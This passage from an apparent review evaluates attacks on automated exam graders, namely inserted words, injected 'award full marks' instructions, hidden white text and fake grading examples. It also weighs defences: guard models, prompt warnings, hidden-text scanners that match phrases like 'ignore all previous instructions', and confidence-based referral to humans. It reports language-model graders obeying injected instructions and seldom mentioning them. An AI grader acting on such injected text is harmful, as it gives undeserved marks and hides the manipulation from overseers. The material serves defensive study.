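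Perplexity is also hard to use on short answers. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) notes that perplexity is sensitive to text length and that repetition can lower it. Suppose someone inserts a word with a probability of 1 in 10,000 into a text with a perplexity of 30, and the probabilities of the other words don't change. Perplexity rises to about 47 in a 12-word answer but only to 31 in a 200-word essay. A limit that works for essays would therefore be useless for short answers, because one unusual word from an honest examinee could push the answer over it.

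Grammar checkers miss some errors and also flag errors that the original writer made. LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, whereas readers who compared altered texts with their originals reported new errors in 40.6%. LanguageTool also found an average of 10.8 errors per unaltered film review used by Mozes and colleagues. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) reports that another automatic checker found fewer errors than expected in student essays. A checker can show whether an alteration added certain kinds of error, but it would not flag "immediately".

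### Fluency ratings from language models

Language models can rate a text's fluency, and their ratings sometimes match people's well. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) found a correlation of 0.86 between a language model's fluency ratings and people's on 100 model-written answers. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) found less agreement on another 100 model-written texts. The model's fluency score matched the human verdict 73% of the time overall, but only 55% of the time for the middle score. Honest but clumsy exam answers may well get that middle score.

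A model can also get the direction of a difference wrong. Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to rewrite English texts so that translation software would translate them badly. Human raters found the rewrites less natural than the originals, but a copy of the model without this training rated the rewrites more natural, at 87 out of 100 compared with 82. LanguageTool also found fewer errors in the rewrites, 1.4 per text compared with 3.5. The training had rewarded low LanguageTool error counts, so that score was no longer an independent check, and a model may favour text written by a closely related model.

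The wording of the prompt can also change the score. *SilentStriker* (2025) prompts the model to be "as generous as possible" and allows 60 to 80 points out of 100 for text that may be meaningless, if it contains recognisable words. "None exits that it stay the scratch" could pass on that scale and fail on the one in *SentAttack*. Asking the model twice doesn't solve the problem. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) points out that a model can give consistent scores that agree little with people's.

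Any study that uses a software score for altered answers needs the same score for the honest ones. Guo and colleagues report that GPT-4o "fully understood" 38% of their altered short film reviews, but give no figure for the unaltered ones, so it is unclear how much of the confusion the attack caused. For exam answers, people should also rate a sample of honest and altered scripts. If they find the honest scripts more natural but the model rates the altered ones as more natural, its ratings are no use for judging that attack, even if they correlate well with human ratings elsewhere.

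## Whether human graders notice

The graders in the 2022 survey found altered answers less natural than honest ones, but proving that someone cheated takes several separate judgements beyond noticing an odd sentence.

| Stage | What happens | Why it may go no further |
|---|---|---|
| Oddness | The grader notices that the text reads strangely | Many honest answers read strangely too |
| Suspicion | The grader believes that the examinee is trying to cheat the software | Haste or weak English seems a likelier cause |
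| Action | The grader speaks to the examinee or reports the answer | Reporting takes time, and the accusation may be wrong |
| Proof | Someone shows that the examinee meant to deceive | The examinee has a believable explanation |

A grader can complete most of these stages and still be mistaken. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes such a mistake by Sören Auer, a computer scientist reviewing papers for the AI conference NeurIPS. He converted one paper from PDF to Word and found hidden instructions addressed to language models. He assumed that the authors had planted them and rejected the paper, but the conference organisers had added them to catch reviewers who were using chatbots. Auer withdrew his objection after he found hidden instructions in a second paper and saw other researchers discussing the matter online.

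### Why a nonsense phrase is easier to prove

According to Filighera and colleagues, a student who puts the same nonsense phrase in every doubtful answer would struggle to explain it, while one who overuses certain adverbs could say it is their writing style.

An exact phrase can be strong evidence. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers of another conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), hid an instruction in every submitted paper that told any language model to use two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion. They flagged 795 reviews by people who had agreed not to use language models, and calculated a probability of 0.0001 that they would wrongly flag even one. They still declined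 to judge the reviewers' intentions. An exam body can't choose an examinee's phrase in advance, but "nowhere changes" in front of eight unrelated answers is also very hard to explain as a coincidence.

Adverbs are different because a pupil who likes one will use it again and again, so that pupil's answers aren't independent of each other. If they were independent, and honest pupils used "immediately" in 5% of their answers, an honest pupil would use it in at least six answers out of eight about four times in ten million. The real chance is higher, so this repetition doesn't prove cheating. A cheat could also switch between several effective words so that none stands out.

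The chance of being caught affects how many people try to cheat. Filighera and colleagues cite research finding that students are more willing to cheat when they see little downside, and that the perceived risk of being caught is a large part of that downside. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a study of medical students in which plagiarism fell from 21% to 2% after their school introduced detection software and penalties together. The study also compared successive year groups, so the fall can't be credited to detection alone.

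On the 2020 figures for Model 8, an examinee who knows four of 20 answers expects 10 marks with the phrase "none would" and 8.4 without it. If being caught means a score of zero, an examinee who cares only about marks has reason to avoid the phrase once they believe the risk of being caught is above roughly 16% (1 − 8.4/10). A harsher penalty would lower that threshold.

### The 2022 suspicion ratings

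Graders in the survey who rated their suspicion 4 or 5 also said whether they would act on it, by speaking to the student or a superior or by taking disciplinary action.

| Suspicion rating | Original answers (120 ratings) | Altered answers (90 ratings) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 72 (60%) | 44 (49%) |
| 2 | 17 (14%) | 19 (21%) |
| 3 | 14 (12%) | 11 (12%) |
| 4 | 11 (9%) | 16 (18%) |
| 5 (highest) | 6 (5%) | 0 |
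| Mean | 1.85 | 1.99 |
| Rated 4 or 5 | 17 (14%) | 16 (18%) |
| Grader would act | 14 (12%) | 5 (6%) |
| Agreement between graders | 0.13 | −0.11 |

Graders were slightly more suspicious of the altered answers on average, but only original answers received the highest suspicion rating. Graders were also more willing to act on suspicions about honest pupils, saying they would do so for 14 of the 17 suspicious ratings of original answers, compared with 5 of the 16 for altered answers. They said this in a survey, where a false accusation harms nobody, so they might well act less often in a real exam.

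### What the statistical test rules out

Filighera and colleagues report that their attack did not significantly increase suspicion. They used the same one-sided test as for correctness, with the same margin of half a point. If the true rise were exactly half a point, a result at least this far below it would occur about 3% of the time (p = 0.031). The test is therefore evidence against a rise that large, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one, so their conclusion that graders suspected the altered answers no more often than the originals is too strong.

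Half a point is also a generous margin on this scale. The originals averaged 0.85 points above the lowest possible rating, so a rise of 0.5 would have increased that distance by more than half.

Another problem is that the test compares ranks rather than means, and most of the ratings were at the bottom of the scale. The test apparently subtracts half a point from each altered answer's average rating, so an altered answer that nobody suspected drops from 1 to 0.5 and ranks below every original.

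If all 30 originals and 24 of the altered answers had scored 1, and the other six altered answers had scored 5, graders would have been certain about a fifth of the altered answers, and the mean would have risen by 0.8. Yet with half a point added to their scores, the originals would have scored higher in 720 of the 900 comparisons, against 576 in the real survey, so the test would have rejected a half-point rise even more firmly. The test can therefore miss a few glaring answers, which are what a cheat has most reason to worry about.

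The share of ratings that were 4 or 5 is easier to interpret. It was 3.6 percentage points higher for the altered answers, with a rough 95% range from 6 points lower to 14 points higher. Even that range is too narrow, because it treats 210 ratings by seven people as if they were independent.

### Seven graders with their own theories

Agreement between graders was slightly above chance for the original answers and slightly below it for the altered ones, so a high rating depended heavily on the grader. Nobody had told the graders what manipulation looks like, and Filighera and colleagues conclude that each one developed a personal theory of cheating.

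This makes it risky to compare a group of four people with a group of three. Each grader of the altered answers supplied a third of that group's ratings. If one of them was usually a point more trusting than the average grader, that alone would have lowered the group's mean by 0.33, more than twice the observed difference of 0.14. One stern grader could have cast as many as 13 of the 14 votes for action against the originals, since each person rated 30 answers. The published totals combine the graders, so they don't show whether one person had this much influence.

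Warning graders that some answers might be manipulated may also have changed their ratings. Because of the warning, graders looked for manipulation in the original answers, where there was none. Without a warning, graders would probably suspect fewer honest answers but might also overlook more altered ones.

### Most suspicious answers would be honest

Even if the difference between 14% and 18% is real, it is of little use for finding cheats. Suppose that examinees have altered 2% of the answers in an exam. The probability that an answer with a suspicion rating of 4 or 5 is an altered one is:

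(0.02 × 0.178) ÷ (0.02 × 0.178 + 0.98 × 0.142) = 0.025

The rating raises the probability of manipulation from 2% to about 2.5%. The table shows the same calculation for 10,000 answers, along with the survey in which Dyrmishi and colleagues asked 378 people to spot computer-altered reviews.

| Reader's judgement | Altered answers flagged (of 200) | Honest answers flagged (of 9,800) | Share of flagged answers that are altered |
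|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion rating of 4 or 5 | 36 | 1,388 | 2.5% |
| Would take action | 11 | 1,143 | 1.0% |
| "Computer-altered" (review survey) | 121 | 2,100 | 5.4% |

Taken at face value, a grader's wish to act on an answer lowers the probability that it was manipulated from 2% to 1%. That figure rests on just five votes to act on altered answers, which is too few to rely on. The readers of reviews did better, but the programs in that survey had changed nearly a quarter of the words.

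The false-alarm rate in a whole exam could be lower than 14%, because SciEntsBank labels all 30 original answers as wrong and graders may be less suspicious of right ones. If half the honest answers were right and graders never suspected those, the share of suspicious answers that are altered would still rise to only about 5%.

If 2% of answers are altered, graders must flag altered answers 49 times as often as honest ones for a flag to be as likely right as wrong. Graders who caught 60% of the altered answers could wrongly flag at most about 1.2% of the honest ones. Readers in both surveys fell far short of that ratio, but they saw each text in isolation. A grader who sees a whole script has better evidence if the same phrase keeps appearing.

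### Who bears the false alarms

Among the original answers, graders were more suspicious of those that were less natural (a correlation of −0.41) or less correct (−0.51). Filighera and colleagues infer that graders without better clues suspect answers that are badly written or wrong. In the group that rated altered answers, the correlations were much weaker, at 0.20 for naturalness and 0.07 for correctness. The difference could come from the inserted words or from having different graders.

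Graders who act on suspicion risk acting against honest pupils. The most suspicious honest answer was to a question about how a geologist could test a rock for calcite. The correct answer was to put acid on the rock and see whether it fizzes. The pupil chose vinegar, which is an acid, but couldn't describe the result and wrote that the geologist would "get the strange then is quiet it". Two of the four graders would have taken action over this answer, compared with one of three for the most suspicious altered answer, the one about the sand and flour.

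False alarms would therefore fall mostly on weak pupils and on those still learning the language of the exam. The chance of a false alarm would also grow with each wrong answer in a script. If each wrong answer has a 14% chance of a rating of 4 or 5, and the ratings are independent, an honest pupil with eight wrong answers has about a 71% chance of at least one such rating. Investigating every such rating would therefore mean investigating most struggling pupils.

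### Looking for altered text in scientific papers

Expert readers also struggle with small changes in long texts. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Reviewer*, altered scientific papers to get better reviews from language models. They recruited 31 master's and doctoral students who knew the field. In one task, the students compared a clean paper with an altered one and said which was altered, or that they couldn't tell. In the other, they were told which type of attack to look for in a single altered paper and marked the paragraph they thought contained it.

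The published accuracy in the paired task seems to exclude respondents who couldn't tell, because for four of the five attacks the accuracy and the share who couldn't tell add up to more than 100%. All the published percentages fit 29 responses per attack, so the underlying counts can be worked out.

| What the attack changed | Published accuracy | Couldn't tell | Chose the right paper (of 29) | Found the right paragraph (of 29) |
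|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling (DeepWordBug) | 62% | 55% | 8 | 24 |
| Punctuation (PuncAttack) | 88% | 41% | 15 | 18 |
| Words, to synonyms (TextFooler) | 63% | 45% | 10 | 7 |
| Words, to others that fit the context (BERT-Attack) | 50% | 72% | 4 | 2 |
| Style, to that of the Bible (StyleAdv) | 73% | 24% | 16 | 4 |

Lin and colleagues call BERT-Attack the stealthiest method because people identified the altered paper only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. But that figure appears to come from eight people, four of whom were right, too few to distinguish guessing from moderate skill. The 72% who couldn't tell are better evidence that the changes were hard to see.

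When single words were changed, the nearest equivalent to inserting an adverb, students picked the right paper in at most 10 of the 29 responses. They had a clean copy for comparison and knew that one paper was altered, and exam graders have neither advantage. But an altered word is much harder to find in a scientific paper than in a 12-word answer, so the counts don't predict how often graders would notice an inserted "immediately".

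The spelling results give some reason to think training could help. Students picked the misspelled paper from the pair in only eight responses, but found the right paragraph in 24 after learning what to look for. The tasks also differ in other ways, so knowing the type of attack may not explain all of the improvement. Moreover, a spelling mistake in an exam is not a sign of cheating.

### Can graders see injected instructions?

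Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which human graders read exam answers containing injected instructions. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* suggests that a human in the loop "would likely catch injections", but doesn't test this. The claim is plausible when the injection is an ordinary sentence in a short answer, since an honest pupil has no reason to demand the top score. It assumes that the grader reads the answer and can see the instruction.

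Human graders may not see an instruction in an uploaded document. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) presents six cases based on real résumés, most of which used white text on a white background or text with very low contrast. Not all of the hidden text was an instruction. One applicant had copied in the job requirements, and another had added a professional certificate. A student could hide keywords in coursework in the same way. An answer box that accepts only plain text removes colours and font sizes, so this trick mainly threatens exams that accept formatted files. Software that searches for hidden text would probably detect it better than a person reading the page.

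A human grader who checks only the automated grader's comments will rarely see a warning of an attack. *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports about 40,000 grading trials on student essays and research papers, most of them with an injected instruction to award full marks. The leading models mostly resisted the instruction but mentioned it in only 1.4% of trials. The rate was 2.3% when the instruction was a single sentence and 0.6% when it was a long paragraph, which also told the model not to mention it. GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, never mentioned the instruction, even though it raised its scores by nearly 20 percentage points on average.

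Finding a hidden instruction doesn't show why it was written. *PhantomLint* (2025) reports hidden instructions in doctoral and coursework theses, including one that told language models to replace every word of the text with "cheater", which would ruin a summary but wouldn't raise a grade. The paper also describes an instruction that authors hid in a manuscript to find out whether reviewers were using a language model. ICML forbids authors to inject instructions and asks reviewers to report any they suspect, but since February 2026 it has not penalised instructions meant only to detect language model use. A grader therefore has to read the instruction itself before drawing conclusions about the person who wrote it.

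### How to build a better study

A better study of whether graders become suspicious would give each grader a mix of honest and altered work, as a study of correctness should. Graders should see whole scripts, because they can notice a phrase repeated across answers only if they read several answers by the same person. The scripts should include right answers, weak answers and honest work by second-language writers, and the study should report a separate false-alarm rate for each group.

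The order of the questions matters too. Graders could first mark the scripts as usual, with space for comments, to show what they notice without a warning. The researchers could then ask whether any scripts seemed suspicious and whether the graders would act on them. After that, a separate panel could hear the examinee's explanation and decide whether the evidence proves intent. To test training, the researchers could show examples of attacks to a random half of the graders before they begin. Filighera and colleagues recommend such training, but it could increase false alarms as well as detections, so the study would need to report both.

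The study would also need many more ratings. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in high suspicion ratings from 14% to 18%, researchers would need about 1,600 independent ratings of each version, which would take more than 100 graders at 30 answers each. Seven graders could reliably detect only a rise to roughly double the original rate. Confirming a low false-alarm rate also takes a large sample. Even if graders flagged none of 250 honest answers, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.2%.

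## Whether software can detect altered answers

Human graders often read only a sample of the scripts, but software can screen all of them. Signs of an attack may appear in the answer, in the automated grader's confidence, in the reasons it gives for a grade, or in its accuracy across the whole exam.

### Guard models

Simple software can detect some attacks. Filighera and colleagues point out that it could quickly flag a nonsense phrase that a student adds to every answer. Injected instructions are harder to list in advance because examinees can word them in so many ways. An exam body can screen for them with a guard model, a separate model that flags signs of manipulation in each answer before the grader processes it.

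*Important You should give me full credits!* tested several guards on its three kinds of attack. PIGuard, a model built to recognise injected instructions, did best overall. OSS-Guard, which follows a written policy on what to flag, did slightly better than PIGuard on handwritten instructions but missed nearly all the other attacks.

| Attack | Caught by PIGuard | Caught by OSS-Guard |
|---|---|---|
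| Handwritten instructions | 93.9% | 95.8% |
| Automatically refined instructions | 88.0% | 6.5% |
| Long series of made-up grading examples | 78.1% | 3.3% |

The handwritten instructions resemble well-known attacks on chatbots, but the made-up examples contain no command for a filter to detect. Llama-Guard, a general safety filter for conversations, caught almost none of the attacks.

PIGuard's detection rates vary widely by subject and type of answer, which its averages don't show. In the tests with GPT-5-Mini as the grader, it caught every handwritten instruction in the short answers but only 75% of those in essays. It caught 96% of the made-up examples in chemistry but 51% in earth science. A one-sentence instruction may be easier to miss in a long essay, but that wouldn't explain the gap between the two sciences. An exam body would need to test a guard on its own questions.

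These rates also come from attacks that weren't designed to get past a guard. The refinement program, for instance, learned from the grader's scores but got no feedback from PIGuard. Filighera and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers could usually bypass automatic detectors by adjusting their methods. A guard for injected instructions is also unlikely to flag an extra "immediately", because the word isn't an instruction.

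### False alarms among 100,000 answers

The June 2026 study doesn't give a false-alarm rate for its guards, but its other figures imply one. Recall is the share of altered answers that the guard flags, and precision is the share of flagged answers that are altered. If *a* is the share of altered answers in the test, then:

false-alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × a ÷ (1 − a)

For handwritten instructions, PIGuard had a recall of 0.939, a precision of 0.996 and an accuracy of 0.968. These figures are consistent with a test in which about half the answers were altered, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.939 × 0.004 ÷ 0.996, or 0.4%. For the other two attacks, the rate is between 0.4% and 0.5%.

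Precision would fall below 99.6% in an exam, where far fewer than half the answers are altered. The next table assumes 100,000 answers, a false-alarm rate of 0.45%, and cheaters who all use handwritten instructions.

| Share of answers altered | Altered answers flagged | Honest answers flagged | Share of flagged answers that are altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,878 of 2,000 | 441 | 81% |
| 0.5% | 470 of 500 | 448 | 51% |
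| 0.1% | 94 of 100 | 450 | 17% |

At the 2% rate, human graders' suspicion ratings from the 2022 survey were right only 2.5% of the time, though those graders were looking for a single extra word. If cheating is rare, even PIGuard would flag more honest examinees than cheaters.

The detailed results for GPT-5-Mini are consistent with 11 false alarms among about 2,500 honest answers, so the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from half to nearly twice the observed rate. Seven of the 11 were among 500 answers about artificial intelligence, a rate of 1.4%, and none were among 500 chemistry answers.

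Vocabulary may be part of the reason. *InjecGuard* (2024) tested guards on harmless texts containing words that are common in attacks, such as "ignore". Existing open-source guards judged fewer than 60% of these texts correctly, when guessing would give 50%. A physics student who writes "we can ignore air resistance" could set off such a guard. PIGuard was designed to reduce this problem, but the results for artificial intelligence suggest that false alarms are still more likely in some subjects than in others.

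A model that detects most altered answers can still flag many honest ones. The June 2026 study also describes the detection performance of OSS-20B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model, as strong. With one of its two policies, the model caught 87% to 96% of the handwritten instructions in the GPT-5-Mini tests, but the same figures imply that it flagged 11% to 29% of honest answers, depending on the subject. At a rate of 20%, it would flag 19,600 of the 98,000 honest answers in the first row of the table.

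### Warnings in the grading prompt

A simpler defence is to warn the grader. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* suggests a rule against treating commands in the student's text as instructions, but does not test it. The June 2026 study tested four warnings. The first puts markers around the answer and tells the grader to trust nothing between them, the second lists common tricks to disregard, the third tells the grader to keep to the original rubric, and the fourth combines all three.

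The warnings changed the scores of honest answers by less than 1%, but they were much less effective than PIGuard. The table shows how often attacks still raised the score.

| Grader | Handwritten, with warning | Handwritten, with PIGuard | Made-up examples, with warning | Made-up examples, with PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 54.0% | 6.3% | 72.8% | 14.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.3% | 22.2% | 56.3% | 23.0% |
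| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 3.3% | 0.8% | 40.1% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2% | 4.1% | 84.4% | 16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.9% | 7.0% | 72.7% | 18.2% |

With PIGuard, the made-up examples still raised the score in 15% to 23% of attempts. The average gain was 4% to 9% of the scale with PIGuard and 12% to 40% with a warning.

The PIGuard columns show the results if every flagged answer gets the score it would have had without the attack. To do this, an exam body would have to remove the added text and regrade the answer, or give the answer to a human grader. If it rejected flagged answers instead, as in the study's basic design, honest examinees would lose the marks for any answers flagged by mistake.

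The published rate of 22.2% for handwritten attacks on Gemini doesn't fit this assumption. PIGuard missed only about 6% of those attacks, so at most about 6% should still have raised the score. Gemini may have scored some answers higher by chance when it graded them again, or the figure may be a mistake. Without Gemini, the range for the made-up examples is 15% to 18%.

The position of a warning may affect how well it works. The researchers measured attention, the weight that a model gives to each part of its prompt, in Qwen3-4B. The warning with markers, which comes before the student's answer, cut attention to an injected instruction by 54.5%. The list of tricks and the reminder about the rubric, which come after the answer, cut it by 28% and 32% respectively. This was a case study of one small model, but putting the warning first takes no extra effort.

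### Off-topic essays

Some examinees memorise an essay and submit it whatever the question is. Das, Vadi and Yadav (2024), in *Transformer-based Joint Modelling for Automatic Essay Scoring and Off-Topic Detection*, built a grader that also checks for such essays. It is trained only on genuine essays on the set topic, which it converts into lists of numbers, recording their average and variation. It then measures how far a new essay lies from that average, relative to that variation, and gives the essay zero if the distance passes a threshold.

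The researchers tested the detector on school essays and on essays from a commercial writing test.

| Content of the essay | Caught, school essays | Caught, commercial test |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish built around relevant keywords | 99.8% | 93.1% |
| Repeated sentences | 99.0% | 86.1% |
| Text generated by GPT-2 | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| Off-topic text between a relevant opening and ending | 91.0% | 90.5% |
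| Sentences from famous speeches added | 75.2% | 74.1% |

The detector works best when most of the essay is nonsense or irrelevant, and less well when a real essay contains some borrowed material. It would be little help with the germination answer, which is about roots with or without the adverb.

Its false alarms are a bigger problem than PIGuard's. The published precision and recall, together with the approximate size of the test sets, imply that it flagged between 1% and 13% of genuine school essays, depending on the topic, and about 5% for a typical topic. At that rate, 4,900 essays would wrongly get zero in an exam with 98,000 genuine ones. A low threshold for flagging is reasonable if a person then reads each flagged essay, but not if the software automatically gives it zero.

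### Hidden text

When examinees upload formatted documents, software can compare the text in the file with the text visible on the page. *PhantomLint* describes a scanner that does this for PDF files and web pages. The scanner first looks for passages similar to ten stock phrases, such as "ignore all previous instructions". It then makes an image of the part of the page that should contain the passage and runs text recognition on it. If suspicious words are in the file but not in the image, the scanner reports them as hidden. This method doesn't depend on how the author hid the words, so it works for white text, tiny text, text behind a picture and text beyond the edge of the page.

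The scanner found the hidden instruction in all 113 real documents that contained one, including 65 CVs and two theses. Errors in text recognition led it to wrongly flag three of the 3,257 papers that ICML accepted in 2025, a false-alarm rate of 0.09%.

The perfect detection rate probably overstates how well the scanner works, because most of the study's documents came from web searches for phrases known from earlier attacks, and the scanner looks for similar phrases. It might miss hidden keywords that only repeat the job requirements or the answer key. The scanner also ignores visible instructions by design, so it can't replace a guard model.

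Speed could be a problem for a large exam. Scanning each of the real documents took an average of 44 seconds on a 2021 laptop. At that speed, one such laptop would take about 51 days to scan 100,000 documents, though an exam body could divide the work among many computers.

### Referring uncertain grades to people

A grader's confidence is the probability it assigns to the label it outputs. Before the alteration, BERT's confidence was only 0.45 to 0.65 for many of the answers that later fooled it, compared with at least 0.8 for most of the wrong answers it rejected. After the alteration, it labelled the first group "correct" with similar confidence. An exam body that sent all grades with a confidence below 0.65 to human graders would therefore catch many of these answers without recognising the inserted words.

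Filighera and colleagues recommend such referrals but don't say how many honest answers would fall below the threshold. They also count each altered version separately in their graphs, so an answer with hundreds of successful versions has far more influence than an answer with only a few. Referral could therefore catch a larger or smaller share of cheats than the graphs suggest.

In *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had the language model gpt-oss-20b grade SciEntsBank's "unseen domains" answers as correct or incorrect, and it was right 70.4% of the time. They tried three measures of confidence: asking the model how sure it was, reading its label probabilities, and checking whether it gave the same grade repeatedly. None was reliable enough alone, so they combined them with answer length and a measure of how often human graders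 had given similar answers different labels.

Setting aside the 40% of answers with the lowest combined confidence raised accuracy on the rest to about 90%. In an exam with 100,000 answers, people would grade 40,000 and the software would make about 6,000 errors on the other 60,000. In *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026), the software graded 35% to 65% of answers at expert level across three datasets and left the rest to people.

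The same group later reported a lower referral rate. *CHiLLER* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) tested a grader on 180 answers from a master's course in data mining. The grader made 12 large errors, meaning grades at least two marks from the teacher's.

| Confidence needed to accept a grade | Answers sent to the teacher | Large errors among them | Exact agreement on the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
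| 0.45 | 19 (11%) | 8 of 12 | 78.9% |
| 0.50 | 29 (16%) | 9 of 12 | 82.1% |
| 0.60 | 53 (29%) | 11 of 12 | 86.6% |

The teacher would have to grade more than 16% of the answers, because the researchers used 657 other graded answers from the same exam to train the grader and 139 to adjust its confidence. The software alone would have decided only 151 of the 976 grades. This initial grading would be a smaller share of the work for a larger exam, but an exam with new questions each year would need a new batch of graded answers each time.

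Referral also works only if the attack leaves the grader unsure. One of the graders that Raikote and colleagues tried had not been adapted enough to the course, and it gave full marks with maximum confidence to an answer that explicitly asked for them. No confidence threshold would have sent that answer to a teacher. Referral is therefore better suited to catching small changes in borderline answers, and an exam body that uses a language model would also need a guard against injected instructions.

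### Checking the grader's reasons

Many language-model graders give an explanation with each score. In the June 2026 study, the explanation after a successful attack often contained phrases such as "following your updated instruction, I assign a higher score". The researchers therefore added an output guard, which checks the explanation for signs like these and withholds the score if it finds any. They designed the guard after seeing the attacks, and the published results don't show how much it adds beyond screening the answers.

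Searching for telltale phrases may add little with other graders. In the trials by Wanjura and colleagues, GPT-4o mini's output contained no mention of the injected instruction, so such a search would have missed every case.

A more promising check would compare the grader's explanation with the answer. One of the made-up examples in the June 2026 attack pairs a blank answer with a full score and an explanation that praises the answer's account of "two layers of stochastic units". A grader that copies this pattern will credit the examinee with points that are not in the script. Software could look for each credited point in the answer and flag the script if one is missing. Nobody seems to have tested this as a defence against cheating, and the check would also flag honest answers whenever the grader invented a detail for other reasons.

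### Overall accuracy and the camouflage score

An exam body can also check a sample of the software's grades against human ones for a fall in accuracy. Li and colleagues' camouflage attack score gives more weight to attacks that this check would miss. The score's multiplier depends on *r*, the share of the grader's accuracy that survives the attack. It comes from the beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1, with both parameters set to 0.5, which makes the curve U-shaped.

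| Accuracy ratio *r* | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0.99 or higher | 3.20 |
| 0.90 | 1.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 1.46 |

The multiplier is therefore lowest when accuracy has halved, and it rises again as the damage becomes more obvious. Its top value is arbitrary because it depends on the cap of 0.99. With a cap of 0.999, an attack that left accuracy unchanged would get a multiplier of about 10.

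The published results for SciEntsBank show how this can distort a comparison. The sentence that asks the grader to play a game succeeded 99.9% of the time on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 5.4% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B. Yet its camouflage score was higher on Llama (0.75) than on Qwen (0.64).

These scores also come from attacks on every answer in the data, whereas only a few examinees are likely to cheat in an exam. If 2% of answers are altered and half of those gain an undeserved grade, the grader's accuracy falls by one percentage point, say from 80% to 79%. An exam body would need about 25,000 human-graded answers from before the cheating began, and another 25,000 from after, to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall.

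Li and colleagues report higher camouflage scores when an attack reverses grades in both directions. Suppose a grader marks 100 answers and grades 80 correctly. If an attack makes it accept ten wrong answers that it had rejected, its accuracy falls to 70%. If the attack also makes it reject ten other wrong answers that it had accepted by mistake, accuracy returns to 80%, although 20 grades have changed. Rejecting ten right answers instead would lower accuracy to 60%, but the number of accepted answers would stay the same, so a check on the pass rate would not detect the attack. Either way, the second set of changes takes away ten marks that examinees already had, so a cheat who wrote all 100 answers would gain nothing overall.

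## How exam bodies handle suspect answers

Besides screening answers for signs of an attack, an exam body can train its grader to reject the tricks it expects. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues at the US National Board of Medical Examiners tried this with ACTA, a grader that gives each answer the grade of the most similar answer already graded. They used 36,735 answers that 24,235 medical students in the United States and Canada had written to 71 questions.

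### Three tricks that need only the question

The researchers simulated what students might write if they didn't know the answer. None of the tricks requires access to the grader.

| What the simulated student writes | Replies tested | Accepted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Words copied from the description of the patient | 14,657 | 6.1% |
| A summary of the case (written by ChatGPT) | 573 | 18.9% |
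| The right answer listed with plausible wrong ones | 584 | 43.5% |

A single rate for all the replies would be about 8%, because 93% of them consist of copied words. It would not show the higher rate for the most effective trick.

The study doesn't report how often ACTA accepts honest wrong answers, so these rates aren't net gains. A student who copies words also loses the chance of guessing correctly. The rate for lists applies only to lists that contain the right answer, because the researchers put it in every one. If 60% of students' own lists contained it, ACTA would accept about 26% of their lists, plus any it accepted that contained only wrong answers.

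The tricks come from an earlier study by several of the same researchers, *The Vulnerability of AI-based Scoring Systems to Gaming Strategies* (Baldwin, Yaneva and colleagues, 2025). According to Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues' summary of it, listing several answers succeeded 57% of the time, and five other tricks succeeded between 6% and 16% of the time: random words, consecutive words and medical terms from the case, keywords picked by a subject expert, and a summary by GPT-3.5. Lists succeeded far more often than the other tricks in both studies, but the difference between 57% and 43.5% suggests that their exact success rate depends on how researchers compile them.

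### Why the simulated replies count as wrong

The researchers labeled every simulated reply incorrect, even though three exactly matched real correct answers. This is mostly safe for copied words, because a description of symptoms rarely names the disease. Summaries are less clear-cut. In one, a man on anti-malaria drugs showed signs of hemolysis (the breakdown of red blood cells). The correct answer was hemolysis due to G6PD deficiency, an inherited condition, so the summary contained half the answer.

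Lists are wrong only under the exam's scoring rules. If any list containing the right answer earned the mark, ACTA would be correct to accept the lists it did, and its errors would be the 56.5% that it rejected. If only the first answer counted, the result would depend on the order. The 43.5% figure therefore can't be applied to an exam with different rules, even if it uses the same software.

### Training on simulated attacks

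The researchers added 70% of the simulated replies, labelled as wrong, to ACTA's training data and tested ACTA on the other 30%. To see how well it handled an unfamiliar trick, they also trained it on two of the tricks and tested it on the third.

| Trick | Before training | After training on all three | After training on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied words | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Case summary | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
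| Listed answers | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% |

Training on all three tricks worked well, but the test was fairly easy because the training and test replies answered the same 71 questions and came from the same generating methods. ACTA looks for the closest match, which for a new list will often be an old list labelled wrong in training.

The more informative results are for tricks left out of training, where acceptance of lists and summaries still fell sharply but acceptance of copied words rose slightly. The paper says that training on lists markedly improved ACTA's handling of the other two tricks, but its own figures support this only for summaries. Summaries may also have been less new than they seem, since they reuse many words from the case.

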